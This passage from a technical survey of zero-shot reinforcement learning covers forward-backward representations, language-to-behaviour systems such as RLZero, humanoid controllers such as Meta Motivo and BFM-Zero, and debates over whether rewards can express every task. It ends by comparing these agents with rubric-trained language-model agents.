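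The frames may show blurred or physically impossible poses, and they don't contain the joint angles and speeds the policy needs. In the second stage, the system therefore replaces each frame with the most similar frame from the agent's own recorded experience, for which the full state is available. It compares short stacks of frames because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In the third stage, it averages the FB features over the matched states, as Pirotta and colleagues do, and runs the policy for the resulting z.

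Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero with 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, including "cartwheel" and "walk using three legs", using five random seeds per instruction. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret images, compared videos of each agent with videos of a baseline agent. RLZero won 83.2% of these comparisons. GenRL, which generates a similar video but then trains a new policy to match it, won 76.8%. The two are about equally good by this measure, since the difference is only 8 of 125 comparisons. But GenRL needed three to five hours of training per instruction, while RLZero needed about 25 seconds, mostly to find matching frames.

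The judge is a weak point of this test. Sikchi and colleagues cite evidence that such models agree with people up to 79.3% of the time. Their second measure scores each agent by how closely it matches the states that RLZero selected, which favours RLZero. Neither measure shows how often a person would say the robot had done as asked.

Each stage can fail separately. The video model was small and sensitive to wording, and it produced poor videos for "kick" and "raise hand while standing in place". The matching stage sometimes responded to the background instead of the body. Because Walker's head and legs look almost alike, it also confused them and picked upside-down poses. Even with perfect matches, the average ignores the order of the frames. Some instructions are also hard to show in a video, such as that a certain area is forbidden.

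The intermediate steps let a person check the video and the matched frames to see which stage went wrong. Sikchi and colleagues also trained a small network to map the sentence's position in the shared space directly to a z. This network produces no video to inspect, and its win rate on Walker was 65.7%, compared with 91.4% for the full system.

The first stage is unnecessary if a video already exists. RLZero was tested on clips from YouTube and video generators against a method that trains a new policy for each clip. It won 80% of the comparisons on a two-dimensional humanoid and all 35 on a three-dimensional one.

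Later systems connect language to pretrained policies in other ways. *Plan, Don’t Pose* maps text directly into the task-vector space of a frozen behavioural foundation model, so one model interprets the text and another controls the movement. It is designed for long instructions with several parts. *OMG* (2026) translates language, audio or human movement into a reference motion for a humanoid robot to follow.

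A language model could also choose the numbers in z directly. In *TacStyle* (2026), a model such as GPT-4 responds to requests like "wipe the table with more pressure" by picking a value from a range, given only what the two ends of the range mean. This works because *TacStyle* trains the policy so that its style changes predictably along the range. The components of an FB task vector have no such meaning, because rotating F and B together leaves the training loss unchanged. A language model would therefore have no basis for choosing their values.

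### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can also write a reward function in code. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) argues that rewards are a natural link between language and movement, because people ask for outcomes, such as a robot standing up, rather than motor torques. Rewards are also easy to combine and adjust, but the system still has to find a policy for them by planning or reinforcement learning. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure in which a language model writes several candidate rewards, the system trains a policy for each, and the best policy guides the next round.

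A zero-shot agent could remove most of this work. It would run the code on 10,000 stored states, compute z from the results and show the behaviour seconds later, so a user could try many versions of a request in an afternoon. None of the language systems described here does this, so how well it would work is unknown.

The reward code is often wrong. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports that code written in one attempt often contains syntax errors or refers to variables that don't exist. These errors are at least easy to detect. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), rewards written in one attempt also led to worse performance on six robot-hand tasks, especially long ones and those with fast movement. A zero-shot agent would add its own errors when it compresses the reward into z. If the robot then did the wrong thing, the user would need to check both the code and the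 fitted reward to find out why.

Some requests also don't fit the format of a reward over states. In one example from *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, a household robot must put apples and eggs in the sink, avoid a stool on the way, and pick up a different type of object each time. A reward over states can penalise being near the stool, but it can express the last request only if the state includes which object the robot picked up before.

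### Training on behaviour labelled with language

The more common way to build a robot that follows language is to include language in its training. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next action. According to *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), these models learn by copying human demonstrations, so they need recordings of what the robot saw and did, together with instructions. People can record these for a robot arm by operating it remotely. Li and colleagues point out that no comparable large datasets exist for controlling a humanoid's whole body, which is one reason they use FB instead. Sikchi and colleagues add that behaviour has to be labelled again in every new domain.

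FB needs only transitions, which an exploring agent can collect without supervision. But it learns about just one body in one environment and nothing about language. RLZero gets its knowledge of language from models trained on internet data.

The two kinds of agent also accept different instructions. A vision-language-action model takes any sentence as input, including one with a prohibition or a sequence of steps, though it may not carry it out. An FB agent takes any reward function over its states, so a user can specify an exact speed and torso height that nobody has ever described in words. But the reward can depend only on what the state contains, so if the state consists of joint angles and speeds, the user can't specify where a cup should be.

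A vision-language-action model's behaviour can depend on the wording of an instruction as well as the task, so a reasonable but unfamiliar paraphrase might fail. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) uses this sensitivity in training by trying alternatives such as "pull the handle toward you" for "open the drawer", since another wording may produce a successful attempt. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) tries to align words and actions more closely by training on trajectories ranked partly by how well the two match.

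An FB agent that receives a reward function doesn't depend on how the task is worded, but it never rejects a task. Every reward function produces some z, and every z selects some policy, even if the features can't express what the user wants. RLZero has the same weakness because it always finds a most similar recorded frame, however poor the match. Both systems could compute a warning, FB from the error in fitting the reward and RLZero from the similarity of the frames. A vision-language-action model that maps a sentence straight to actions has no fitted reward or matched frame to check.

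## Training data and the control of humanoid bodies

A reward, a pose or a sentence can only select one of the policies an agent has already learned from its training data. If a user rewards Walker for being in the air, but no transition in the buffer shows it with both feet off the ground, then no recorded state earns the reward. The task vector is therefore zero, and every action has the same value. Even if the user supplied a suitable state from elsewhere, the agent would have no evidence about which actions lead there.

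### Overestimated values for unseen actions

Actions missing from the data also distort what the agent learns about the recorded actions. Each FB update relies on a prediction for the policy's next action, which is the action with the highest predicted value, whether or not it was recorded. Predictions for unrecorded actions are guesses, and the policy tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated.

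Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 5. The data contain one of them, and the estimates for the other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those nine estimates is then about 6.5 on average. The policy picks that action, and the update passes the excess of 1.5 back to the previous state. If this happens at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.98, the total error grows to about 74. An online agent would try the action and find that it is worth only 5, but an offline agent never gets this correction.

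Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, observed this in a maze. As the buffer became smaller and less varied, FB's predicted values rose, although the resulting policies earned little. Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training:

FB loss + α ( E[ F(s, a′, z)·z ] − E[ F(s, a, z)·z ] )

Here a is the recorded action and a′ comes from a distribution that favours actions with high predicted values. Reducing the penalty lowers the values of unrecorded actions that the model rates highly, relative to recorded ones. Averaging over many task vectors z applies the penalty to every task at once. The algorithm adjusts the weight α during training because fixed weights gave unreliable results.

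A second version replaces F·z with F·B(s′), so that it lowers predicted visits instead of values. It assumes that an unfamiliar action is unlikely to reach any given state. Lowering predicted visits lowers values only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. If a user penalises a hazard, predicting fewer visits to it makes the unfamiliar action look safer.

To demonstrate the problem, they deleted every leftward action from a maze buffer and asked the agent to reach two goals from the upper left corner. The remaining data were sufficient for reaching both goals, but FB reached neither. The version with conservative values reached both.

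They then ran tests on 17 tasks with Walker, Quadruped, Jaco and a maze. They used three buffers of data, two collected by exploration algorithms and one by random actions. Each score is out of 1,000 and is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Training data | FB | Conservative values | Conservative visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions from each buffer | 99 | 148 | 136 |
| All three full buffers | 256 | 267 | 271 |
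| Full RND buffer only | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| Full random-action buffer only | 111 | 131 | 133 |

The penalty helps most when data are scarce and doesn't reduce performance when they are plentiful. On the small buffers, the agent with conservative values scored 20% higher than CQL, a single-task method that uses the same kind of penalty and was given each task's rewards. On data from agents that had practised one task, however, FB scored only a tenth as much as CQL. The penalties multiplied FB's score by 5.6 to 6.8, but it stayed below CQL's.

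A score of 148 out of 1,000 is still poor. Conservatism prevents the agent from acting on false estimates but provides no information about what the actions missing from the data would do. Adding better data later may not easily fix this. In the thesis, Jeen took agents trained on 100,000 random transitions and continued training them on the full RND buffer. After 250,000 steps, they were no better than agents trained from scratch. Letting pretrained agents continue to learn by acting didn't reliably improve them either.

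### Incomplete observations and no data in advance

So far the agent has received the complete state, which real sensors rarely provide. Jeen distinguishes two errors caused by incomplete observations. If F and the policy receive them, the agent misjudges its situation and what will follow from it. If B receives them, the agent computes the wrong task vector, because the reward depends on details that B can't distinguish.

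Jeen tested FB on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped after either adding noise to the observations or blanking a fifth of them at random. In five of the six cases, FB scored less than half of its score with complete states. Jeen then gave F, B and the policy a recurrent network each, which summarises the last 32 observations and actions. This recovered nearly all of the lost performance on Quadruped. The recurrent networks also beat the simpler approach of supplying the last four observations together, except on Walker, where the two were about equal.

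An agent with memory can also detect a change in dynamics, since a heavier body responds differently to the same action. Jeen trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at the usual values and at twice those values. The version with memory did about as well as the best alternative or better in every setting. However, training collapsed when F and B both used transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

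Another chapter describes PEARL, an agent that starts with no data and controls the heating and cooling of a simulated building for a year. It has only three hours to experiment first. It trains several neural networks to predict the building's next state, and during those hours it tries the actions whose predicted rewards differ most between networks. It then searches for a good sequence of actions at every step and retrains the networks daily. In one of three buildings, PEARL's emissions were 31% lower than those of a conventional rule-based controller, but in the other two they were slightly higher.

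The three hours contributed little, since the networks' predictions became noticeably better than those of untrained networks only after 72 hours of experimenting. PEARL therefore probably owes much of its success to the daily retraining. Jeen calls this zero-shot control because the agent has no earlier practice in the building, but PEARL isn't a zero-shot agent under the definition that bars planning and further learning.

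### Collecting data where the agent is uncertain

Most zero-shot agents learn from data that a separate exploration algorithm collected. That algorithm has no access to what F and B have learned, so it may keep collecting data they already predict well. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) lets the FB agent choose its own data instead.

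The agent trains several copies of F from different starting values. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. The agent draws random task vectors z, computes the variance of the predicted values F·z across the copies for each one, and runs the policy with the largest variance. It chooses again every 100 steps. All copies share one B, because separately trained pairs of F and B could differ by just a rotation.

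This is the opposite of conservatism, which makes an agent avoid actions it knows little about because it can't try them during training. An agent that can try them should do so to learn their effects.

In tests on 15 tasks in five simulated environments, the agent needed considerably less data than one that chose its task vectors at random. The difference was small for Cheetah, where random task vectors worked fairly well. Choosing random *actions* worked badly in all five environments. The method could probably be more efficient, because it doesn't calculate how much the agent would learn about other policies from running one.

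### Why complex bodies need guidance

A humanoid body is much harder to explore because it is unstable. Most actions make it fall, so an untrained agent collects a lot of data on falling and lying on the ground. B then learns to distinguish these states, and the agent trains its policies to reach them, which produces more of the same data.

The FB loss does not favor walking over twitching on the floor, so it does not break this cycle. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reports that with poor data, FB agents tend to collapse to a few policies that are of little use for later tasks.

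*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot. When the agent explored with random task vectors, its movements stopped becoming more varied, its performance on later tasks declined and it dragged its feet. Penalising unnatural movement reduced the dragging but made the data even less varied. Hu and colleagues suspect that the penalty favoured standing still.

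### Adding human movement: FB-CPR

Tirinzoni and colleagues' method, forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularisation (FB-CPR), uses motion-capture recordings of human movement to guide training. The recordings contain body positions and estimated velocities, but no actions, rewards or descriptions.

FB-CPR first turns each recording into a task vector z by averaging B over its states, as in imitation from a demonstration. Each recording therefore corresponds to one of the agent's policies, π_z. If the recording shows a cartwheel, π_z should do a cartwheel.

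A second network, the discriminator, measures how far the agent is from this. It receives a state and a task vector, and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the recordings rather than from the agent running π_z. The agent's reward for that state is

log( D / (1 − D) )

For a perfect discriminator, the reward is the logarithm of how much more common the pair is in the recordings than in the agent's behaviour. A pair that is four times as common in the recordings gives a D of 0.8 and a reward of 1.39, while one that is four times as common in the agent's behaviour gives a reward of −1.39. The agent therefore earns more reward by visiting states that it has visited too rarely compared with the recordings.

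The discriminator needs the task vector z as well as the state. Without it, an agent could earn a high reward for dancing when z stands for a walk, because dancing also occurs in the recordings. In tests, removing z from the discriminator's input made the agent worse at reproducing motions but hardly affected its performance on reward functions.

A further network, the critic, learns the discounted total of this reward. The policy then maximises

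F(s, a, z)·z + α Q(s, a, z)

where Q is the critic's estimate and α sets the weight of imitation. The first part trains the agent to carry out the task that z represents, and the second keeps its movements close to the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a version without the first part, and it did worse on both rewards and motion tracking.

FB-CPR trains on the usual mixture of random task vectors and vectors for reaching single states, and adds vectors for recorded motions. The random vectors still matter because later rewards may not correspond to any recorded motion or single pose.

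The agent trains online. It runs policies for a sample of task vectors, stores the transitions, updates every network and repeats, so its data improve as its policies do. To test whether good data alone was enough, the researchers trained an offline FB agent on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected. The offline agent did substantially worse, even with a correction for overestimated values.

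### Meta Motivo

The agent trained this way is called Meta Motivo. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces the term "behavioural foundation model" to earlier work on imitation with FB, and extends it to whole-body humanoid controllers more generally. Meta Motivo is one such controller, though its humanoid exists only in simulation. The body has 24 rigid parts, its state is described by 358 numbers, and each action by 69. The recordings came from AMASS, a large public collection. Training used 8,902 motions lasting about 29 hours, and testing used another 990.

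The agent had to maximise 45 reward functions, reach 50 poses and track recorded motions. For comparison, other agents trained separately on each task, and a planner searched for actions using the simulator itself. Goal-TD3 is a goal-conditioned agent, ASE is an earlier zero-shot method that also uses motion recordings, and Diffuser plans with a learned model.

| Agent | Return on reward tasks (300 steps) | Poses reached | Test motions tracked |
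|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent trained for each task | 250 | 98% | 94% |
| Planner with the simulator | 179 | 73% | – |
| Goal-TD3 | – | 44% | 91% |
| ASE | 106 | 22% | 40% |
| Diffuser | 85 | 14% | – |
| FB-CPR | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| FB-CPR with a larger network | 180 | 66% | 84% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the smaller agent averaged 73.4% of the best task-specific agents' performance across seven measures. Four of these concern tracking, where the agent does best, so giving rewards, poses and tracking equal weight would lower the average to about 68%. Still, FB-CPR needed 12 seconds to infer a reward task and carry it out, while the planner with the simulator took at least half an hour per episode and Diffuser about five hours.

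The average for reward tasks also conceals large differences between types of movement:

| Type of task | FB-CPR's return as a share of TD3's |
|---|---|
| Standing | 89% |
| Walking and running | 87% |
| Sitting, lying and similar | 71% |
| Moving while crouched | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 57% |
| Crawling | 48% |
| Rotating | 40% |
| Jumping | 38% |
| Handstand | 16% |

The agent's results varied even among crawling tasks. It earned 90% of TD3's return for holding one crawling posture, but only 8% when it also had to move quickly. Missing policies explain only part of the shortfall, since Tu and colleagues raised scores on 45 humanoid tasks just by computing the task vector differently.

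Returns also don't measure whether a movement looks right. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare clips of FB-CPR and TD3 on all the reward and pose tasks. On the reward tasks, the raters judged that both succeeded about equally often, although TD3 had much higher returns. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On the pose tasks, TD3 succeeded more often, but the raters preferred FB-CPR's movements in 69% of cases and TD3's in 6%.

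A reward for moving forward at a certain speed doesn't specify how the arms should swing. TD3 uses whichever gait gets the most reward, while FB-CPR bases the unspecified details on human movement. Someone who writes simple rewards may prefer human-like movement to a higher return.

The researchers report that FB-CPR performs poorly on tasks very different from the recorded movements, particularly movements on the ground, and that it sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. They also note that it senses only its own body, so it can't navigate a building or handle objects. They had removed recordings in which people interacted with objects, such as by stepping onto a box.

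### From simulation to physical robots

Li and colleagues adapted FB-CPR for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. They trained their agent, BFM-Zero, entirely in simulation, using 40 recorded motions of several minutes each. In simulation, 463 numbers describe the full state, but the physical robot's sensors provide only 64, which cover its joint positions and speeds, its rotation and the direction of gravity.

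This is again a problem of partial observation, which Li and colleagues also solve with memory. The policy receives a history of the robot's sensor readings and actions. F, B and the critics also receive the full simulated state, since the robot runs only the policy. During training, the simulator varies the robot's masses, friction and centre of mass, adds sensor noise and pushes the body. An extra critic penalises movements that could damage the hardware, such as driving a joint to its limit.

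These changes reduce performance. Li and colleagues compared BFM-Zero with an idealised version that observed the full state and was trained and tested in a simulator without variation. BFM-Zero was about 2% worse at tracking, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards. They suspect that the varied training data make it harder to infer the task vector from a small sample of labelled states. On one task, most samples produced good policies, but a few produced very poor ones. Moving the agent to a second simulator changed its scores by less than 7%.

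On the physical robot, one model carried out all three kinds of instruction without further training:

- It tracked walking, dancing, fighting and sports movements, including some reconstructed from ordinary video.
- It moved through sequences of poses. When a pose was physically impossible, it settled into a natural one nearby.
- It followed rewards for speed, turning, wrist height and pelvis height. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with raised arms.

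The robot also kept its balance when people kicked or pushed it, and stood up again after they dragged it to the ground. Throughout, its task vector represented only a static pose with outstretched arms, so the recovery movements came from the policy itself. These demonstrations are impressive, but Li and colleagues chose a few tasks and report no success rates for the physical robot.

The humanoid failed most clearly when Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to its torso and asked it to stand on one leg. It lost its balance and hit its surroundings within five seconds. Searching for a better task vector with new trials in the simulator let it stand for more than 15 seconds. The search did not change the networks, so they already contained a suitable policy. Because the search needs new trials, Li and colleagues call this few-shot adaptation.

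Hu and colleagues wanted to train their agent, FB-MEBE, without recordings because no comparable collection of four-legged movement exists. The agent explores by aiming for states that are rare in its buffer. It estimates how common each stored state is, q(s), and picks exploration goals with a weight proportional to q(s)⁻², so a state that is a tenth as common gets a hundred times the weight. Four-fifths of its exploration uses these goals, and the rest uses random task vectors. A separate critic favours natural movement.

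In simulation, FB-MEBE followed speed commands better than the other FB agents compared, especially fast commands. At tilting the body, it did about as well overall as a version that picked past states without favouring rare ones, but it learned more slowly and was worse at small tilts, which a robot experiences often without any special exploration.

Hu and colleagues then ran the agent on a physical Unitree Go2, using a joystick to set the reward. The robot followed speed commands, tilted its body, changed its height and walked forward with its body pitched at 15°. They believe this is the first physical robot to run an FB agent trained online without outside data. These hardware results are also demonstrations without success rates.

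### What imitation data cost

Motion capture makes humanoid control feasible by narrowing the range of tasks. TD3 scored 251 for a handstand, so the simulated body can do one, but FB-CPR, which was trained to resemble the recordings, scored 41 and mostly can't. BFM-Zero also depends on its recordings. Its average error was about a third higher on poses from a different collection, although Li and colleagues caution that the two sets of poses may differ in difficulty.

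The user can't undo this narrowing with a larger reward. The weight α is fixed during training, and the agent normally rescales every task vector to the same length. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore doesn't change the balance between carrying out the task and moving like a person. If the two conflict, the robot may move naturally without doing what the user asked.

More varied recordings would help, and Tirinzoni and colleagues found that larger networks made better use of larger collections. But motion capture is expensive, and recordings of people don't show useful robot movements that humans can't make. For example, a humanoid might be able to turn its torso all the way round to reach a shelf behind it.

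Exploration without recordings avoids the bias towards human movement, but researchers must still choose what the robot explores. Hu and colleagues directed FB-MEBE's exploration towards rare combinations of forward and sideways speed for speed commands, and towards rare body orientations for tilting. They chose these quantities because they knew what the later tasks would be. For the speed tasks, they also excluded states in which the body tilted more than 21.5°, because a falling robot also reaches unusual speeds. Searching the full state would require fewer such decisions, but estimates of which states are rare become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

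## How this differs from training an agent to maximise a reward

A zero-shot agent trains before anyone gives it a task. Touati and colleagues call this "a shift from the reward-centric RL paradigm" towards agents that can follow arbitrary instructions. Zero-shot training changes who supplies the reward and when, but the agent still maximises a reward, so whether their description is right depends on what "reward-centric" means.

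The designer of an ordinary agent builds the reward into its policy during training. A zero-shot agent trains on invented rewards instead, and the user supplies the reward for the actual task afterwards, as an input. Di Ventura and colleagues formally define the objective of zero-shot reinforcement learning as the usual expected discounted return, averaged over the reward functions that users may later supply, so the designer no longer chooses a single reward.

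### Why uncertainty doesn't make the agent cautious

Ollivier's result shows that when several reward functions share a task vector z, the best policy for z is the optimal policy for their average, r_z, so the agent doesn't need to hedge between them.

The proof is short. Let d_z(s) be the discounted number of visits that the policy for z makes to state s. Its expected return for a reward function r is the sum of d_z(s) r(s) over all states. The visits are the same for every reward function that shares z, since the policy can't tell them apart. Averaging over those reward functions therefore gives

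E[ Σ d_z(s) r(s) ] = Σ d_z(s) E[ r(s) ] = Σ d_z(s) r_z(s)

The right-hand side is the ordinary return for the single reward function r_z, so a policy that is optimal for r_z also has the best average performance. Noise in the calculation of z only changes which reward functions go into the average, so this conclusion still holds.

Suppose two equally likely reward functions share a task vector. Both give 0.9 per step in the left-hand room. In the right-hand room, one gives 10 per step and the other gives −8. The average there is 1, so the best policy goes right and stays, though many people would prefer the certain 0.9. The agent behaves as if the right-hand room always gave 1, because r_z contains no information about the spread. Ollivier calls such policies "sharp": they go straight to the highest value of r_z and stay there if they can.

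The theorem describes the policies with the best average performance, but FB does not train for average performance. Still, a perfectly trained FB agent has equally sharp policies, each optimal for a reward in the span of B. Soft FB acts randomly because of a bonus for randomness, not because of uncertainty about what the user wants.

Subtracting a multiple of the variance of the return across reward functions from the objective would make the agent more cautious. In the example, the variance of the reward per step is 81 in the right-hand room and 0 in the left-hand one, so subtracting 0.2% of the variance would send the agent left. Ollivier shows that if every state has an independent random reward, such a penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states. The average of four independent rewards, for example, has a quarter of the variance of one. He adds that it isn't obvious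 how to build the penalty into a training algorithm in general, though it would be simpler with FB.

### Agents that keep learning the reward

An agent that goes right and gets −8 per step will stay there, because its task vector is fixed and it doesn't observe rewards as it acts. If it could see the reward after one step in the room and then choose again, half of the time it would stay for 10 per step, and otherwise it would move left for 0.9. Ignoring travel time, it would earn an average of 5.45 per step after the first, compared with 1 for the agent that can't learn.

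Learning also changes which risks are worth taking. If the bad outcome were −12 instead of −8, the right-hand room would be worth −1 on average, and the zero-shot agent would go left. An agent that can learn should still try the right-hand room once, unless it gives future rewards very little weight.

Rupf and colleagues, and Bagot and colleagues, describe agents that adapt in this way by learning the task vector from rewards as they act. Rupf and colleagues also describe a version that draws a task vector at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it. Another version gives older rewards less weight so that the agent can follow a task that changes.

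Uncertainty makes these agents explore rather than act cautiously. They have to experience the −8 before they avoid it, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be expensive if the bad outcome were a broken robot.

Ollivier accepts that zero-shot methods assume the reward is fully known. For cases where it isn't, he suggests meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly from the rewards it receives.

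### The argument that reward is enough

If zero-shot agents still maximise a reward, they may not differ fundamentally from agents trained to maximise one. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. On this view, an instruction is a way of specifying a reward function, and a zero-shot agent does ordinary reinforcement learning except that it receives the reward function after training.

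Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, defend the stronger hypothesis that intelligence itself can arise from maximising a reward, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. They argue that in a complex world, maximising even a simple reward requires many abilities. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help, and might eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned to play Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It developed openings, tactics and a sense of territory, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

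They also argue that learning from recorded data is not enough. Even many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can discover new behaviour and fill the gaps in its knowledge that matter most. This is a serious objection to offline zero-shot agents, which overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. Another of their objections, that prediction alone provides no principle for choosing actions, doesn't apply to FB, because FB trains its policies to maximise invented rewards.

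Their argument suggests another way to build an agent that follows instructions. Silver and colleagues point out that people can supply rewards themselves, for example with a thumbs-up or a comment. An agent rewarded for satisfying people's requests would have to learn to understand those requests, so one fixed reward could produce an agent that does many different tasks on demand.

This is still a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how much experience such an agent would need. An agent with many abilities also may not let a user direct them. The pebble collector may learn to sail a boat, but it will sail only where that helps it collect pebbles. A user who wants driftwood instead has to change its reward and let it learn again, unless its original reward already depended on following requests. The hypothesis is mainly about how an agent becomes capable, whereas Touati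 and colleagues study how a user can choose what a trained agent does.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

For a zero-shot agent, a task is a reward function. If some tasks can't be written as reward functions, an agent that handles any reward function can't do every task.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a goal can be written as a reward. They start from a person's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

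- The person can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent.
- The preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition concerns time. Placing the same step t before two histories must multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when some reward r and discount γ give every history h a value u(h) with

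u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

A preference for a robot to divide its time equally between two rooms violates the fifth condition. After an hour in either room, an hour in the other is better. The first step can therefore reverse the ranking of what follows, which multiplying by γ(t) can never do.

The discount in this formula may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational. Zero-shot agents normally use one discount factor, chosen before training, so they can be unable to represent some goals that satisfy all five conditions.

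Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, instead define a task by behaviour, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they find examples that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current step) can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do and the state records only the agent's position.

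A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The task is to use different colours in the two rooms, so "red, then blue" and "blue, then red" are both acceptable. A policy's value V is the sum of what it earns in each room, which means that

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones. So if both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, both unacceptable ones must have it too. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, because each would still need a higher value than both unacceptable ones, and then the totals couldn't be equal.

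This limit matters little to a user who is happy with either pattern, because they can reward red in the first room and blue in the second, and the agent will do something acceptable. It matters more when the user also cares how bad different failures are. Abel and colleagues describe a grid with a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether waiting at the start is better than walking into the fire. Zero-shot agents often fall short of the best policy, so their users have good reason to rank the mistakes, and some rankings can't be expressed as a reward.

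Adding information to the state often solves the problem. If the state on the grid included the direction of the last move, a reward for repeating that move would express the task. The designer of an ordinary agent can add this information and retrain, but the user of a zero-shot agent can't, because its networks accept only the state description used in training. The designer of a zero-shot agent must therefore include in the state whatever later tasks will depend on, without knowing what those tasks are.

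Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random sets of policies may not resemble what people ask for.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For each acceptable policy, and every policy that differs from it by a single action, the algorithm computes how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above all others. A zero-shot agent already estimates visits of this kind, but the algorithm also needs a finite environment, known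 dynamics and a list of acceptable policies, which nobody could write for a humanoid robot.

Another option is to use several rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues against relying on a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several components can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the button example, one component could count red presses and another blue presses, and a policy would be acceptable if neither total was zero. Successor features can estimate both totals for a given policy. But a task vector combines them into one weighted sum, so the agent would need an extra search to find a policy that meets both conditions.

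### Instructable agents trained with rewards

The most widely used instructable agents today are built on language models. Developers first pretrain these models without rewards, to predict text in very large collections, and then train them further, partly with rewards. Touati and colleagues propose a different kind of training, but in 2023 they described this kind of reward-free pretraining as something that reinforcement learning lacked.

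*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources for these rewards: human feedback, answers that a program can check, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model uses to score a response. Checkable answers work well for mathematics and code, but *RUBAS* (2026) notes that many real tasks have to be judged on several dimensions. Rubrics help with these tasks.

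*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. Each training example pairs a question with a rubric. The agent writes several reports, and a judge model scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in the rubric. The main part of the reward is the weighted average of these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If two criteria have weights of 2 and 1 and scores of 4 and 2, this part is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/3 = 0.83. The agent also earns rewards for format, citations and searching.

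The question is the instruction here, and the rubric is used only to train the agent. A later user asks a question without supplying a rubric. An FB agent instead takes the reward function as its instruction.

| | Single-task agent | Zero-shot agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in training | One, from the designer | Many, usually invented by an algorithm | Many, from people, programs and rubrics |
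| Instruction in use | None | A reward function, or something converted into a task vector | A request in words |
| When the task changes | Train again | Compute a new task vector | Write a new request |
| Reasoning or planning in use | Usually none | None | Often extensive |

Touati and colleagues wrote that multi-task agents generalise only within a family of related tasks. For language-model agents, that family has become very broad. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that was trained on 600 tasks, then on 865 others from ten domains in two rounds of rubric-based training, and finally tested on 220 tasks outside its training domains. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples of research tasks also improved performance on tests of expert reasoning.

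So training with rewards doesn't confine an agent to the tasks it was rewarded for, and an agent can become instructable without the shift that Touati and colleagues describe. But these results don't show that reward is enough. Training on a few thousand tasks generalises to many others only because the model has already learned so much from text. Silver and colleagues doubted that language modelling alone would produce the full range of linguistic abilities, and the use of rewards after pretraining fits that view. It doesn't test their hypothesis, however, because a test would require the abilities to come from the reward.

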